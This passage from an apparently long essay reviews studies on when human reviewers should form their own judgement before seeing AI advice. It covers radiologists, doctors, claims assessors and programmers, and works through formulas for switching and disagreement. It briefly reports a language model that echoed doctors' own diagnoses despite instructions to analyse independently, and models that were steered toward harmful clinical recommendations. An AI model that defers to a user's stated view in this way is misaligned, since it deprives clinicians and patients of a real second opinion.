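Findings close to the cut-off for the flags provide a neater test. The AI flagged a finding it rated at 62% but not one it rated at 58%, although the evidence in the image was presumably about as strong. When radiologists could see the AI's output from the start, they marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it. Among those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. A statistical model of the same data put the jump at 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 for those who judged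 first. The radiologists who judged first changed very few answers after seeing the flags, so much of their 11-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence.

This influence was weak for findings that need immediate care, where an error would have been most serious. The two groups marked 67% and 65% of these findings as present when they were flagged, compared with 76% and 65% of the less urgent flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the dangerous findings and paid less attention to the flags.

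The researchers compared right and wrong advice only on the kinds of finding where they expected experts to agree. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's answer at once. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%, respectively. Both differences are in the direction expected from weaker anchoring, but with so few participants the four-point gain could easily be chance.

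The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even when their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they switched only about 5% of the time. In effect they worked alone, often spending little time on the AI's output after revealing it. This is close to the opposite of what apparently happened with the meals.

Judging first also seems to have made these radiologists less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For each finding, the researchers asked whether the radiologist would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had judged first. For findings that need immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%. The pattern is only suggestive, because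 rates varied a lot between individuals and some radiologists never asked for a colleague's view. Still, it fits with the small number of revisions, since radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis seem to have dismissed the AI's disagreement.

Judging first did not take measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from one minute to over six, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Judging first did feel slower to the radiologists, who gave the AI an average of 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether it had made them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also called the AI useful on 17% of images, while the other group did so on 36%.

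The experiment can't distinguish reluctance to change one's mind from reluctance to reopen finished work. After revealing the AI's output, a radiologist had to go back through a long form to change anything. Radiologists might have made more revisions if the interface had listed only the disagreements. They also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made a second look seem less worthwhile.

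### Doctors and a language model

The AI in these older experiments produced a label or a number. A language model also produces reasons, which people can discuss with it, so they may respond to it differently. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 American doctors who worked with a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and listed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each doctor was in.

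In one group, 27 doctors consulted the AI from the start. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference works and web searches. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which produced its own analysis and a table comparing the two.

Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82%. Before seeing the AI, the second group had scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. So the AI helped in both orders, and the three-point difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 1.7 points in favour of judging first. A moderate advantage to seeing the AI first is therefore still possible, but a large advantage to judging first is unlikely on these cases.

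On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This result is less secure than the overall comparison. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), reports using a t-test for it. A t-test on individual cases treats them as unrelated, although each doctor completed about four, and this tends to make chance differences look more reliable than they are.

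Unlike the radiologists, these doctors were willing to revise their answers. Fourteen of those who judged first asked the AI nothing beyond the required steps, and all 14 still changed an answer. Across the judge-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's input in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system may have encouraged revision by listing every disagreement with a short critique and requiring doctors to revise or keep each response. Whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer, at least 95% of the doctors were willing to use the system in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study about AI.

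The trial has a flaw that matters to anyone trying this habit with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. Doctors who judged first were therefore getting a second opinion that partly repeated their own. The order of judgement changed both the quality of the advice and the doctors' response to it, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

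*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with eight models from five developers, in which a clinician's proposed diagnosis or plan changed what the models recommended, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. A reviewer should therefore record their first answer where the machine can't read it. If an assessor types "I would refuse this claim, do you agree?" and the chatbot agrees, its agreement is very weak evidence that the claim should be refused.

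Doctors who judged first spent 57 seconds longer per case than the others (688 versus 631), a modest difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors, all in the judge-first group, had not fully followed the instructions. Excluding them increased the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed first and then reviewed the AI's suggestions, while residents used the AI as they worked. Any difference between the groups could be due to their training as much as to when they saw the AI's suggestions.

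None of these clinical comparisons measured how the order affects doctors when a language model is wrong, which matters most for automation bias. Everett and colleagues scored the final answers without separating the cases by whether the AI had erred. The 12 cases in which scores fell show that the AI's input could do harm, but the rate at which bad advice did harm can't be calculated, because the number of times the doctors received bad advice is unknown.

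### Why overall accuracy can stay flat

The next table gives accuracy when people saw the AI's advice at once, then accuracy when they judged first or, for the meals, faced any of the three forcing functions.

| Experiment | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 8% → 27% | about 72% → 67% | 56% → 57% |
| X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) | 62% → 66% | 96% → 94% | 91% → 90% |
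| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | not measured | not measured | 85% → 82% |

The "about 72% → 67%" for the meals is calculated from the other two columns and the AI's 75% accuracy. In the X-ray row, the overall figures cover all findings, while the other two columns cover only the kinds experts usually agree on. None of the three overall changes is statistically significant.

In the meal experiment, a gain of 19 percentage points on the AI's errors became a gain of one point overall. The reason is that the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals. Writing *a* for the machine's accuracy:

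change in overall accuracy = (1 − *a*) × gain when the machine is wrong − *a* × loss when it is right

For the meals, this is 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 4.75 − 3.75, a net gain of one point. The five-point loss on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the quarter where it was wrong.

The balance becomes less favourable as the machine improves. Suppose the habit had the same two effects on the claims assessor, whose machine is right on 90% of claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the machine gets 100 wrong, and the assessor would decide 19 more of these correctly. The machine gets the other 900 right, and a five-point loss would lead the assessor to decide 45 more of those wrongly. Overall, the assessor would get 26 more claims wrong. The assessor would break even if the loss on claims the machine gets right were only about two points.

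The habit can therefore improve overall accuracy only if it makes people more discriminating, not just less willing to follow the machine. The meal experiment shows some sign of this. With ordinary explanations, people followed the AI about 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. With forcing functions, the figures were about 67% and 48%. The errors were visible in the picture, which probably helped. The radiologists' results are less clear, because their gain on wrong advice was small and uncertain.

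Flat accuracy can also hide a benefit if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that an uncaught machine error costs the insurer five times as much as a correct recommendation that the assessor wrongly overrules, perhaps because the machine tends to miss large frauds. Avoiding 19 uncaught errors would then save as much as 95 wrongly overruled recommendations cost, so the habit would save the insurer money even though it caused assessors to wrongly overrule 45.

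## Revising the first answer after a disagreement

Judging first helps only if reviewers respond well when the machine's output contradicts their answer. The habit's main drawback is that people tend to keep their first answer even when the machine's is better. The radiologists who judged first changed their answer in only about 5% of their disagreements with the AI, so its output could hardly help them.

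### Egocentric discounting

Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, mostly with human advisers. In the usual experiment, the judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) has to answer a question and receives someone else's answer as advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, distinguished judges who decide before hearing advice from judges who hear it first. Later researchers have mostly had the judge decide first and then revise, because this shows how far the advice moved them. They measure the movement as the weight of advice:

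weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the assessor values some water damage at £2,500, sees the machine's estimate of £4,000 and settles on £2,950. The assessor has moved £450 of the £1,500 between the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.3. Keeping the first answer gives a weight of 0, and adopting the machine's gives 1. Judges in these experiments typically average about 0.3.

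Egocentric discounting means giving one's own first opinion more weight than its accuracy deserves after receiving advice. A low weight on advice doesn't prove this bias, because the right weight depends on how accurate the two sides are. If both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the advice should get a weight of 0.5. When accuracy differs, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a standard rule that gives the advice a weight of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the variance of the adviser's. If the assessor's valuations typically miss by twice as much as the machine's, *r* is 4, the right weight is 0.8, and the assessor should settle on £3,700. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, makes the same point about experiments with expert advisers, in which a judge who splits the difference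 with an expert is still discounting the advice.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people. When two AI sources gave advice, participants kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast. Weighting the three forecasts equally would give the same result, so participants discounted the AI advice only if the AI forecasts were more accurate than their own.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, propose that people discount good advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion, and how strong those reasons are, but see only the adviser's conclusion. The judges in their study responded to changes in the quality of the advice but still gave it too little weight. If they are right about the cause, people should discount a machine less when it gives its reasons. Consistent with this, the doctors who received a critique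 of every disagreement revised freely, although the system also made them respond to each one.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests a more charitable explanation: people bring a sensible caution into the laboratory. Trusting the wrong adviser can have serious consequences in everyday life, so a general habit of discounting advice may serve people well even if it loses them money in an experiment. This defence is weaker for the assessor, whose employer can measure how often the machine is right.

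### Whether recording the answer makes it harder to give up

If people cling to answers because they have written them down, judging first makes them less willing to revise. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides some evidence on this. In its first study, 34 students estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates for each food, and gave a final answer. Another 33 students saw six estimates for each food without knowing what the food was, so they had no opinion of their own to defend.

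The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. Advice reduced their average error from 91 to 76 calories, but the students who didn't know the food had an average error of only 66. A plain average of the six estimates would have had an error of 55. Despite having six opinions, the students who knew the food did about as well as if they had averaged two picked at random.

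A second study, with 89 students, dropped the request for a first estimate. The gap remained almost the same, with students who knew the food missing by 76 calories and students who didn't missing by 66. Knowing enough to form an opinion seems to make people use advice poorly, whether or not they record that opinion. This mildly supports the habit of judging first, because an assessor who reads the file will form a view anyway, and typing it out may add little to their attachment to it.

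However, the comparison is between two separate studies, and the students worked alone at a computer on questions nobody has strong feelings about. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that public commitment to an opinion can be powerful. Assessors may find it harder to abandon their first answers if a manager reads them, which is a reason to keep those answers private.

The third study is harder to reconcile with the habit of judging first. Participants estimated a food's calories from five other people's opinions, without knowing what the food was, then learned what it was and could revise. They changed their estimates about 80% of the time, yet their final answers were closer to the truth than those of people who had known the food from the start (an average error of 66 calories, compared with 78). Perhaps reviewers should consider the advice first and the case afterwards.

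The result doesn't transfer well to reviewing a machine. The participants received several independent opinions, and combining such opinions partly cancels out their errors. An assessor who saw one recommendation and no file could only copy it.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) comes closer to the reviewer's choice, because it compares people who formed their own judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. In all five studies, people who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who judged first and then revised, although anchoring would suggest that seeing advice first pulls people towards it. Apparently they treated the advice as a starting point and adjusted away from it, even when it was good. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research,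 people who judged first were more accurate and were less influenced by bad advice. Both groups did better than people with no advice.

### Whether to move, and how far

An average weight of 0.3 can come from two different patterns. Every judge might move 30% of the way to the advice, or three in ten might adopt it completely while the rest ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) argues that people first decide whether to use the advice at all, which the paper calls activation, and then, if they use it, decide how far to move.

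The researchers recruited over 1,100 people online across a series of experiments. In the main experiments, participants looked at paintings, photographs of cities, online comments or census records and chose between two answers, such as whether a comment was sarcastic. They answered on a sliding scale that also showed how sure they were, then saw advice and could move the slider. The advice was the average of about 50 earlier participants' answers, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others it came from a person.

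When advice was labeled as coming from AI, people moved the slider noticeably in 34% of responses about sarcasm and 54.5% of those about cities, with the other two tasks in between. The label affected how often people moved the slider, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far they moved it when they did. People were also more likely to use advice from whichever source they thought was better at the task, though this belief didn't affect the size of the change. They were less likely to move the slider when they were sure of their first answer, and more likely to when the advice was confident.

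These percentages can include participants who became more certain of the same answer, or less certain without crossing the midpoint, so they aren't rates of switching sides.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then ran the experiment with 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy. The advice came from a real AI model that was right on 83% of the images. Dermatologists who were told the advice came from an AI revised their answers on only 29.7% of images, and their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%. Those with more years of practice were less likely to revise. Most of the possible benefit was lost at the first step, when dermatologists decided whether to use the advice.

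An assessor who must either pay or refuse a claim can only keep the first answer or switch to the machine's. There is no second step, so the result depends on switching in the right cases.

### How people respond when the AI disagrees

*Beyond AI advice* has the largest set of figures on switching. It pooled ten datasets of over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and false headlines, judging reviews, and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time overall.

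People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the person wrong, the person adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time (the uptake of correct advice, or HR, for "hit rate"). When the AI was wrong and the person right, the person adopted the AI's answer 20% of the time (the uptake of wrong advice, or FAR, for "false alarm rate"). People resisted wrong advice fairly well, but mainly because they resisted advice in general.

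The study compared this with the hybrid confirmation tree, Berger and colleagues' procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the machine. The researchers simulated the procedure by taking answers that people had given without AI and calculating what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the machine. The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The second person was needed in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

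The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was also 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. The tiebreakers chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people who had to overrule their own first answer. But they also chose it 53% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because cases that mislead a machine are often hard for people too. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, which is a poor reason to use the tree if the review is meant to catch the machine's rare and serious mistakes.

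The tree also beat AI advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task in which people had to detect fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own, so a tiebreaker was doing little more than guessing. The tiebreaker's skill mattered elsewhere too. Pairing people with a colleague from the top third improved on AI advice by between 5.6 and 17 points, depending on their own skill, but people paired with a colleague from the bottom third would have done slightly better taking the AI's advice.

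The figures of 34% and 80% need some care, because they suggest that every participant wrote down an answer, saw the AI's and then chose between them. The methods section describes three different arrangements:

| How the researchers knew the first answer | Datasets |
|---|---|
| The same person answered, saw the advice and could revise at once | Rearrest; deepfakes; skin lesions (Vodrahalli and colleagues) |
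| The same person had judged the same case in an earlier phase or session | A second skin cancer study; colonoscopy by experts; colonoscopy by non-experts |
| They estimated it from other people who worked without AI | Beer reviews; book reviews; hotel reviews; headlines |

Only the three datasets in the top row match the habit of judging first. In the colonoscopy studies, the sessions were at least two weeks apart, so some of the apparent switching may be ordinary inconsistency, as with the pathologists. For the bottom row, we don't know what each person would have answered alone. The researchers estimated the uptake of advice by comparing groups. They recorded it as zero where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, which probably makes people look more stubborn than they were.

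Another limitation is that the study compares one person who receives advice with two people who don't, rather than comparing the same reviewer judging first and looking at the advice first. The gain of 4.45 points is therefore evidence for involving a colleague, but not direct evidence on whether an assessor working alone should record an answer before opening the recommendation. For that assessor, the two switching rates are the useful part, because they show what goes wrong after a disagreement.

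### How well a reviewer has to switch

*Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the accuracy of a reviewer who starts with an independent answer and then sees the machine's. It assumes two possible answers, independent errors, and a reviewer who never changes an answer that the machine agrees with. Writing *h* for the reviewer's accuracy alone and *a* for the machine's:

final accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*)*a* × HR

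The three terms cover claims that both get right, claims where the reviewer is right and rejects the machine's wrong answer, and claims where the reviewer is wrong and accepts the machine's correction. With the assessor at 70% and the machine at 90%, this becomes:

final accuracy = 0.63 + 0.07 × (1 − FAR) + 0.27 × HR

The values 0.63, 0.07 and 0.27 come from three of the four cells in the earlier table of 100 claims. The next table shows what different responses to a disagreement would produce.

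| What the assessor does after a disagreement | HR | FAR | Claims right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Switches as often as people in the ten datasets | 0.34 | 0.20 | 78 |
| Lets a colleague decide, at the tiebreakers' rates | 0.71 | 0.53 | 85 |
| Always adopts the machine's answer | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Switches with much better judgement | 0.90 | 0.30 | 92 |

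An assessor who judged first and then switched like the people in the datasets would be right on 78% of claims. That is better than working alone, but 12 percentage points worse than approving every recommendation unread. The calculation is only an illustration, since people might defer more to a machine that is right 90% of the time than they did to the weaker systems in the study. Still, it shows how much accuracy an assessor can lose by keeping a first answer when the machine is much more reliable.

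To beat the machine, the assessor's final accuracy has to exceed 0.90, which is 0.63 + 0.27. Subtracting 0.63 from both sides leaves 0.07 × (1 − FAR) + 0.27 × HR > 0.27, and moving the HR term across gives:

0.07 × (1 − FAR) > 0.27 × (1 − HR)

The left side is the share of claims on which the assessor correctly overrules the machine, and the right side is the share on which the assessor wrongly does so. At the rates in the datasets, the left side is 0.056 and the right side is 0.178, so the assessor introduces about three errors for each one corrected. With HR at 0.90 and FAR at 0.30, the figures are 0.049 and 0.027, so the assessor corrects more errors than they introduce.

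Even an assessor who rejected every wrong recommendation would need to accept more than 74% of the correct ones. The required share is higher if the assessor and the machine make some of the same errors, as they usually do. When both are wrong on five claims in 100, the assessor could correct only five of the machine's errors but could wrongly reject 25 correct recommendations, so the required share rises above 80%.

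It might seem that the remedy is simply to switch more often. But the assessor also needs to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the study has a separate measure for that. It comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can distinguish two things from how willing they are to say yes:

discrimination = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who switches equally often for wrong and right advice scores 0. The rates of 0.34 for right advice and 0.20 for wrong advice give a score of about 0.4, while 0.90 and 0.30 give about 1.8. On the study's assumptions, a reviewer who stayed at 0.4 could do practically no better than 90%, however willing they were to switch, and would reach that by accepting nearly every recommendation. To improve on a machine this good, the reviewer needs a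 better way to tell who is right. AI explanations didn't consistently improve that ability in the datasets that included them.

### What a disagreement justifies

Philosophers have debated how to respond when someone equally capable and well informed reaches a different conclusion. The machine has a better record than the assessor, so the two aren't equals, but the arguments still apply. Suppose the assessor has typed "refuse: damage older than the policy" and the machine recommends payment.

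David Christensen defends the independence principle. He argues that when people decide how much a disagreement should change their view, they should set aside the reasoning that produced their own answer. Otherwise they could dismiss any critic by repeating the disputed argument. The assessor could reason that the damage is older than the policy, so the claim should fail, so the machine must be wrong, and could treat every disagreement as further proof of the machine's mistakes.

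Once the assessor sets that reasoning aside, the two records are the only evidence left. The machine is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, so the assessor should think it about 79% likely that the claim deserves payment. If there is no time to look further, the assessor should pay.

The same principle can sometimes favour the assessor. An assessor's confidence can count if there is a record of how reliable it is. Suppose an assessor's "refuse, fairly sure" answers have been correct 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the assessor alone would be right on 9.5% of such claims and the machine alone on 4.5%, so the assessor would be right in about two thirds of the disagreements. The principle would then support refusing. This is another reason to record confidence along with the answer.

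Thomas Kelly objects that this approach discards good evidence. On his total-evidence view, what the assessor should believe depends on all the available evidence, including the documents and the machine's disagreement. If the plumber's invoice shows that the damage came first, it still shows that after the machine recommends payment. An assessor who read the invoice correctly is in a better position than one who misread it, so it seems odd to require both to retreat equally from their first answers. Kelly accepts that the disagreement matters and that a strong enough record could outweigh the assessor's reading of the file, but he denies that the records settle the matter by themselves.

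Kelly may well be right about what the evidence supports, but his advice is hard to follow because the assessor who misread the invoice feels just as entitled to stand firm as the one who read it properly. The switching rates suggest that people are poor at telling these situations apart, because they gave up wrong answers only somewhat more often than right ones. Christensen's rule is safer for someone with only a first impression to go on.

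Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski go further in the machine's favour. Raz, writing about legal and political authority, pointed out that two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if each then weighs the ruling against their own view of the case. The ruling is supposed to replace the reasons the arbitrator has already considered. It has this force when people would do better, by their own reasons, to follow the authority than to judge for themselves. Zagzebski applies the idea to belief. If someone is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes, the authority's view should replace their own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

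On this account, an assessor who is right 70% of the time and accepts that the machine is right 90% of the time should pay the claim, and shouldn't keep the invoice in mind as a reason against. Mixing in their own judgement would only lower accuracy below 90%. That is correct at the switching rates people actually show. But an assessor who satisfies the inequality above does better by sometimes overruling the machine, so the case for replacing their judgement fails.

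The account also raises the question of why the company employs a reviewer, since one who always defers can't correct anything. Raz's own version partly answers this. A ruling replaces only the reasons it was supposed to take into account, so it doesn't override a fact that never reached the arbitrator. If the plumber's invoice is a photograph of handwriting that the program can't read, the program's recommendation doesn't reflect it. Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones, which people can recognise without redoing the work. A recommendation to pay for damage dated next year would be a clear mistake, and he left open whether an authority binds anyone when it makes one.

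### Looking for new evidence

The three positions conflict most sharply when the assessor has nothing to go on except the original file and the two answers. Fresh evidence makes the conflict much less important. For Christensen, it isn't part of the reasoning under dispute. For Kelly, it belongs in the total. For Raz, the machine's verdict can't replace a reason that the machine never considered. A disagreement is therefore best treated as a prompt to find something out, and the assessor could proceed like this:

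1. Find the fact that the two answers depend on. Here it is the date of the damage.
2. Check whether the machine had that fact. It may not have read an attachment, or it may have read a page that the assessor skipped.
3. Look for evidence that played no part in the first answer, such as the plumber's own record of the visit. Before asking for it, decide which reply would lead to payment and which to refusal.
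4. If nothing useful turns up, follow whichever side has the better record on claims of this kind. If a mistake would be serious, ask a colleague to decide without showing them either answer.

Rereading the file for support for "refuse" doesn't count as the third step, because the assessor already found those reasons convincing and doing so again adds very little. Deciding in advance what each reply would mean makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

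According to the records, the odds start at 27 to 7 in the machine's favour, so new evidence must be about four times as likely if the assessor is right as it would be if the machine is right. Suppose the plumber's office would confirm the early date in 90% of cases where the assessor is right, and mistakenly in 10% of cases where the machine is right. Out of 34 disputed claims, the office would confirm the date in an average of 6.3 where the assessor is right and 2.7 where the machine is right. A confirmation would therefore make the assessor 70% likely to be right, and refusing the claim would be reasonable. If the new evidence were instead a vague phrase in the customer's letter that is only twice as likely when the damage is old, the assessor would be only 34% likely to be right and should still pay the claim.

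If every disputed claim had a check as good as that phone call, and the assessor always followed the result, HR would be 0.90 and FAR 0.10. The formula then gives a final accuracy of about 94%, which is better than the machine alone. If the checks were right only 80% of the time, final accuracy would be barely higher than the machine's. These figures don't show whether the improvement is worth the effort of checking about a third of all claims.

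No experiment has tested this procedure as a whole. The closest evidence comes from *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments with 944 participants in total, some people also saw a second opinion on every review, presented as coming from another participant or a different AI. These people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. In the first experiment, where the opinions came from other participants, overall accuracy didn't change significantly and decisions took longer. The researchers suspected that the second opinions did harm by contradicting the AI when it was right.

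In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI than comparable people who had no second opinions, in some cases without rejecting more right answers. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, and the people who chose to ask may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result gives some support to seeking further evidence on selected cases instead of on all of them. Participants had to choose those cases by instinct, but an assessor who has recorded a first answer can choose the cases where the AI's answer differs from it.

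## First answers for text, code and other open-ended work

A claims assessor can compare "refuse" with "pay" at a glance. Essays, programs and analyses are harder to compare, because two good versions may have little text in common. Writing a full version first would also mean the reviewer did the whole job again. So for open-ended work, a first answer has to be limited to part of the output. It still counts as a prior judgement if some outputs would contradict it.

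### Four forms of first answer

Suppose a language model has written a report for the insurer on why water-damage claims rose last year, and a manager has to approve it. The manager has a few minutes to write something down before reading it.

The quickest option is to predict the conclusion, for example "mostly the January frost". If the report reaches a different conclusion, the manager knows to read its argument closely. But a prediction can't expose a bad argument for the expected conclusion. A report that attributes the rise to frost but counts some January claims twice would still match the prediction.

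An expected range works for numbers. About 2,000 claims at about £3,000 each come to £6 million, so the manager might accept any total between £4 million and £9 million. A total of £60 million would stand out. Ranges catch misplaced decimal points and confused units, but they miss smaller errors, such as a reported total of £7 million when the true total is £6 million.

A list of points the output must cover is most useful for catching omissions, which are hard to spot in fluent text because nothing marks them. The manager might note that the report must separate new claims from reopened ones and mention the rising price of repairs. Like the list for the refusal letter, this one tests only the points on it, and a report can cover every point and still get one wrong. For a program, the reviewer can partly avoid this weakness by listing failure cases, which are inputs a careless version would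 handle wrongly, with the right result for each.

The manager could also sketch the method, which is to count claims per policy for each month, leaving out reopened claims. Suppose the report compares total claims and finds a rise of 12%, but the number of policies grew by 10%. Claims per policy then rose by less than 2%, so the frost can account for little of the increase. The manager might not have noticed this using only the prediction and range. A sketch doesn't help catch mistakes in carrying out the right method, such as leaving out a month of data. It also produces false alarms, because many tasks have several sound methods.

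### A code review from start to finish

Programs suit this habit well, because the reviewer can run them and compare the results with the ones they expected. Take a programmer at the insurer who asks a language model for a small function, a piece of code that takes some inputs and returns a result. The task description reads:

> The policy pays up to £5,000 for water damage in a policy year. The customer bears the first £250 of each loss. Given the loss and the amount already paid this year, return the payment.

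Before opening the code, the programmer spends a few minutes on a first answer that uses all four forms:

- **Predicted result:** a loss of £1,000, with nothing paid so far, gives £750.
- **Range:** no payment is below zero or above £5,000.
- **Failure cases:** a loss of £100 gives nothing. A loss of £6,000 gives £5,000. A loss of £3,000, when the company has already paid £4,000 this year, gives £1,000.
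- **Method:** subtract the £250, then limit the payment to whatever remains of the £5,000.

The programmer then opens the model's code, which is in the programming language Python:

```
def payment(loss, paid_this_year):
    remaining = 5000 - paid_this_year
    return max(0, min(loss, remaining) - 250)
```

The last line takes the smaller of the loss and the remaining allowance, subtracts £250, and returns zero if the result is negative. Running the four cases gives:

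| Loss | Already paid | Expected | Code returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £0 | £750 | £750 |
| £100 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £6,000 | £0 | £5,000 | £4,750 |
| £3,000 | £4,000 | £1,000 | £750 |

The ordinary claim comes out as predicted, and every result is within the range. Two of the failure cases don't match because the programmer's sketch of the method subtracts the £250 before applying the limit, while the code applies the limit first. Customers whose loss exceeds their remaining allowance therefore get up to £250 less than the programmer expected.

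This doesn't yet prove that the code is wrong, because the task description doesn't give the order of the two steps. As with the assessor's disputed claims, the programmer needs new evidence, in this case the wording of the policy. If the policy subtracts the £250 first, the code needs correcting. If it applies the limit first, the programmer's expectation was wrong, and checking the policy has kept them from breaking working code.

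A programmer who read the code first could easily have missed the question. The code has everything the description mentions, including a limit, a deduction and a safeguard against negative payments, and it would have passed a quick test with an ordinary claim.

The first answer can still miss errors that the programmer and the model share. Suppose the company's database stores money in pence, but the programmer's tests and the model's code both use pounds. All four tests would pass once the programmer had corrected the order. The live system would then read the £5,000 limit as 5,000 pence and pay £50 on a loss of £1,000. To catch this, the programmer would have to check how the rest of the system uses the function.

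### Using a language model early or late

No experiment seems to have tested this habit on code review. Most of the evidence on open-ended work comes from studies that vary when people can use a language model. In the most detailed of these, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants used seven documents, which varied in relevance and trustworthiness, to decide whether to accept the offer and to write an essay explaining their decision.

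Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four conditions: a chatbot for the first third of the time, for the final third, throughout, or not at all. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition. A language model marked the essays, and its marks agreed fairly well with a researcher's on a sample of 100 participants. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember, for up to seven points. The researchers also measured one-sidedness, the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

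| | Early | Throughout | Late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late. The late group had only about three minutes with it, and 38% of them said they used it little or not at all. But with 30 minutes, people who began on their own scored higher.

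The experiment is good evidence that hurried people do worse if they have to wait for the chatbot, but only suggestive evidence that unhurried people do better. The interaction between the timing of access and the available time was significant, with extra time adding 3.9 points for people with late access but only 0.7 for those with early access. However, none of the differences between pairs of groups at 30 minutes was significant. Late access also produced almost the same essay score as no chatbot at all, so any advantage over early access came from working alone and not from the chatbot's later help.

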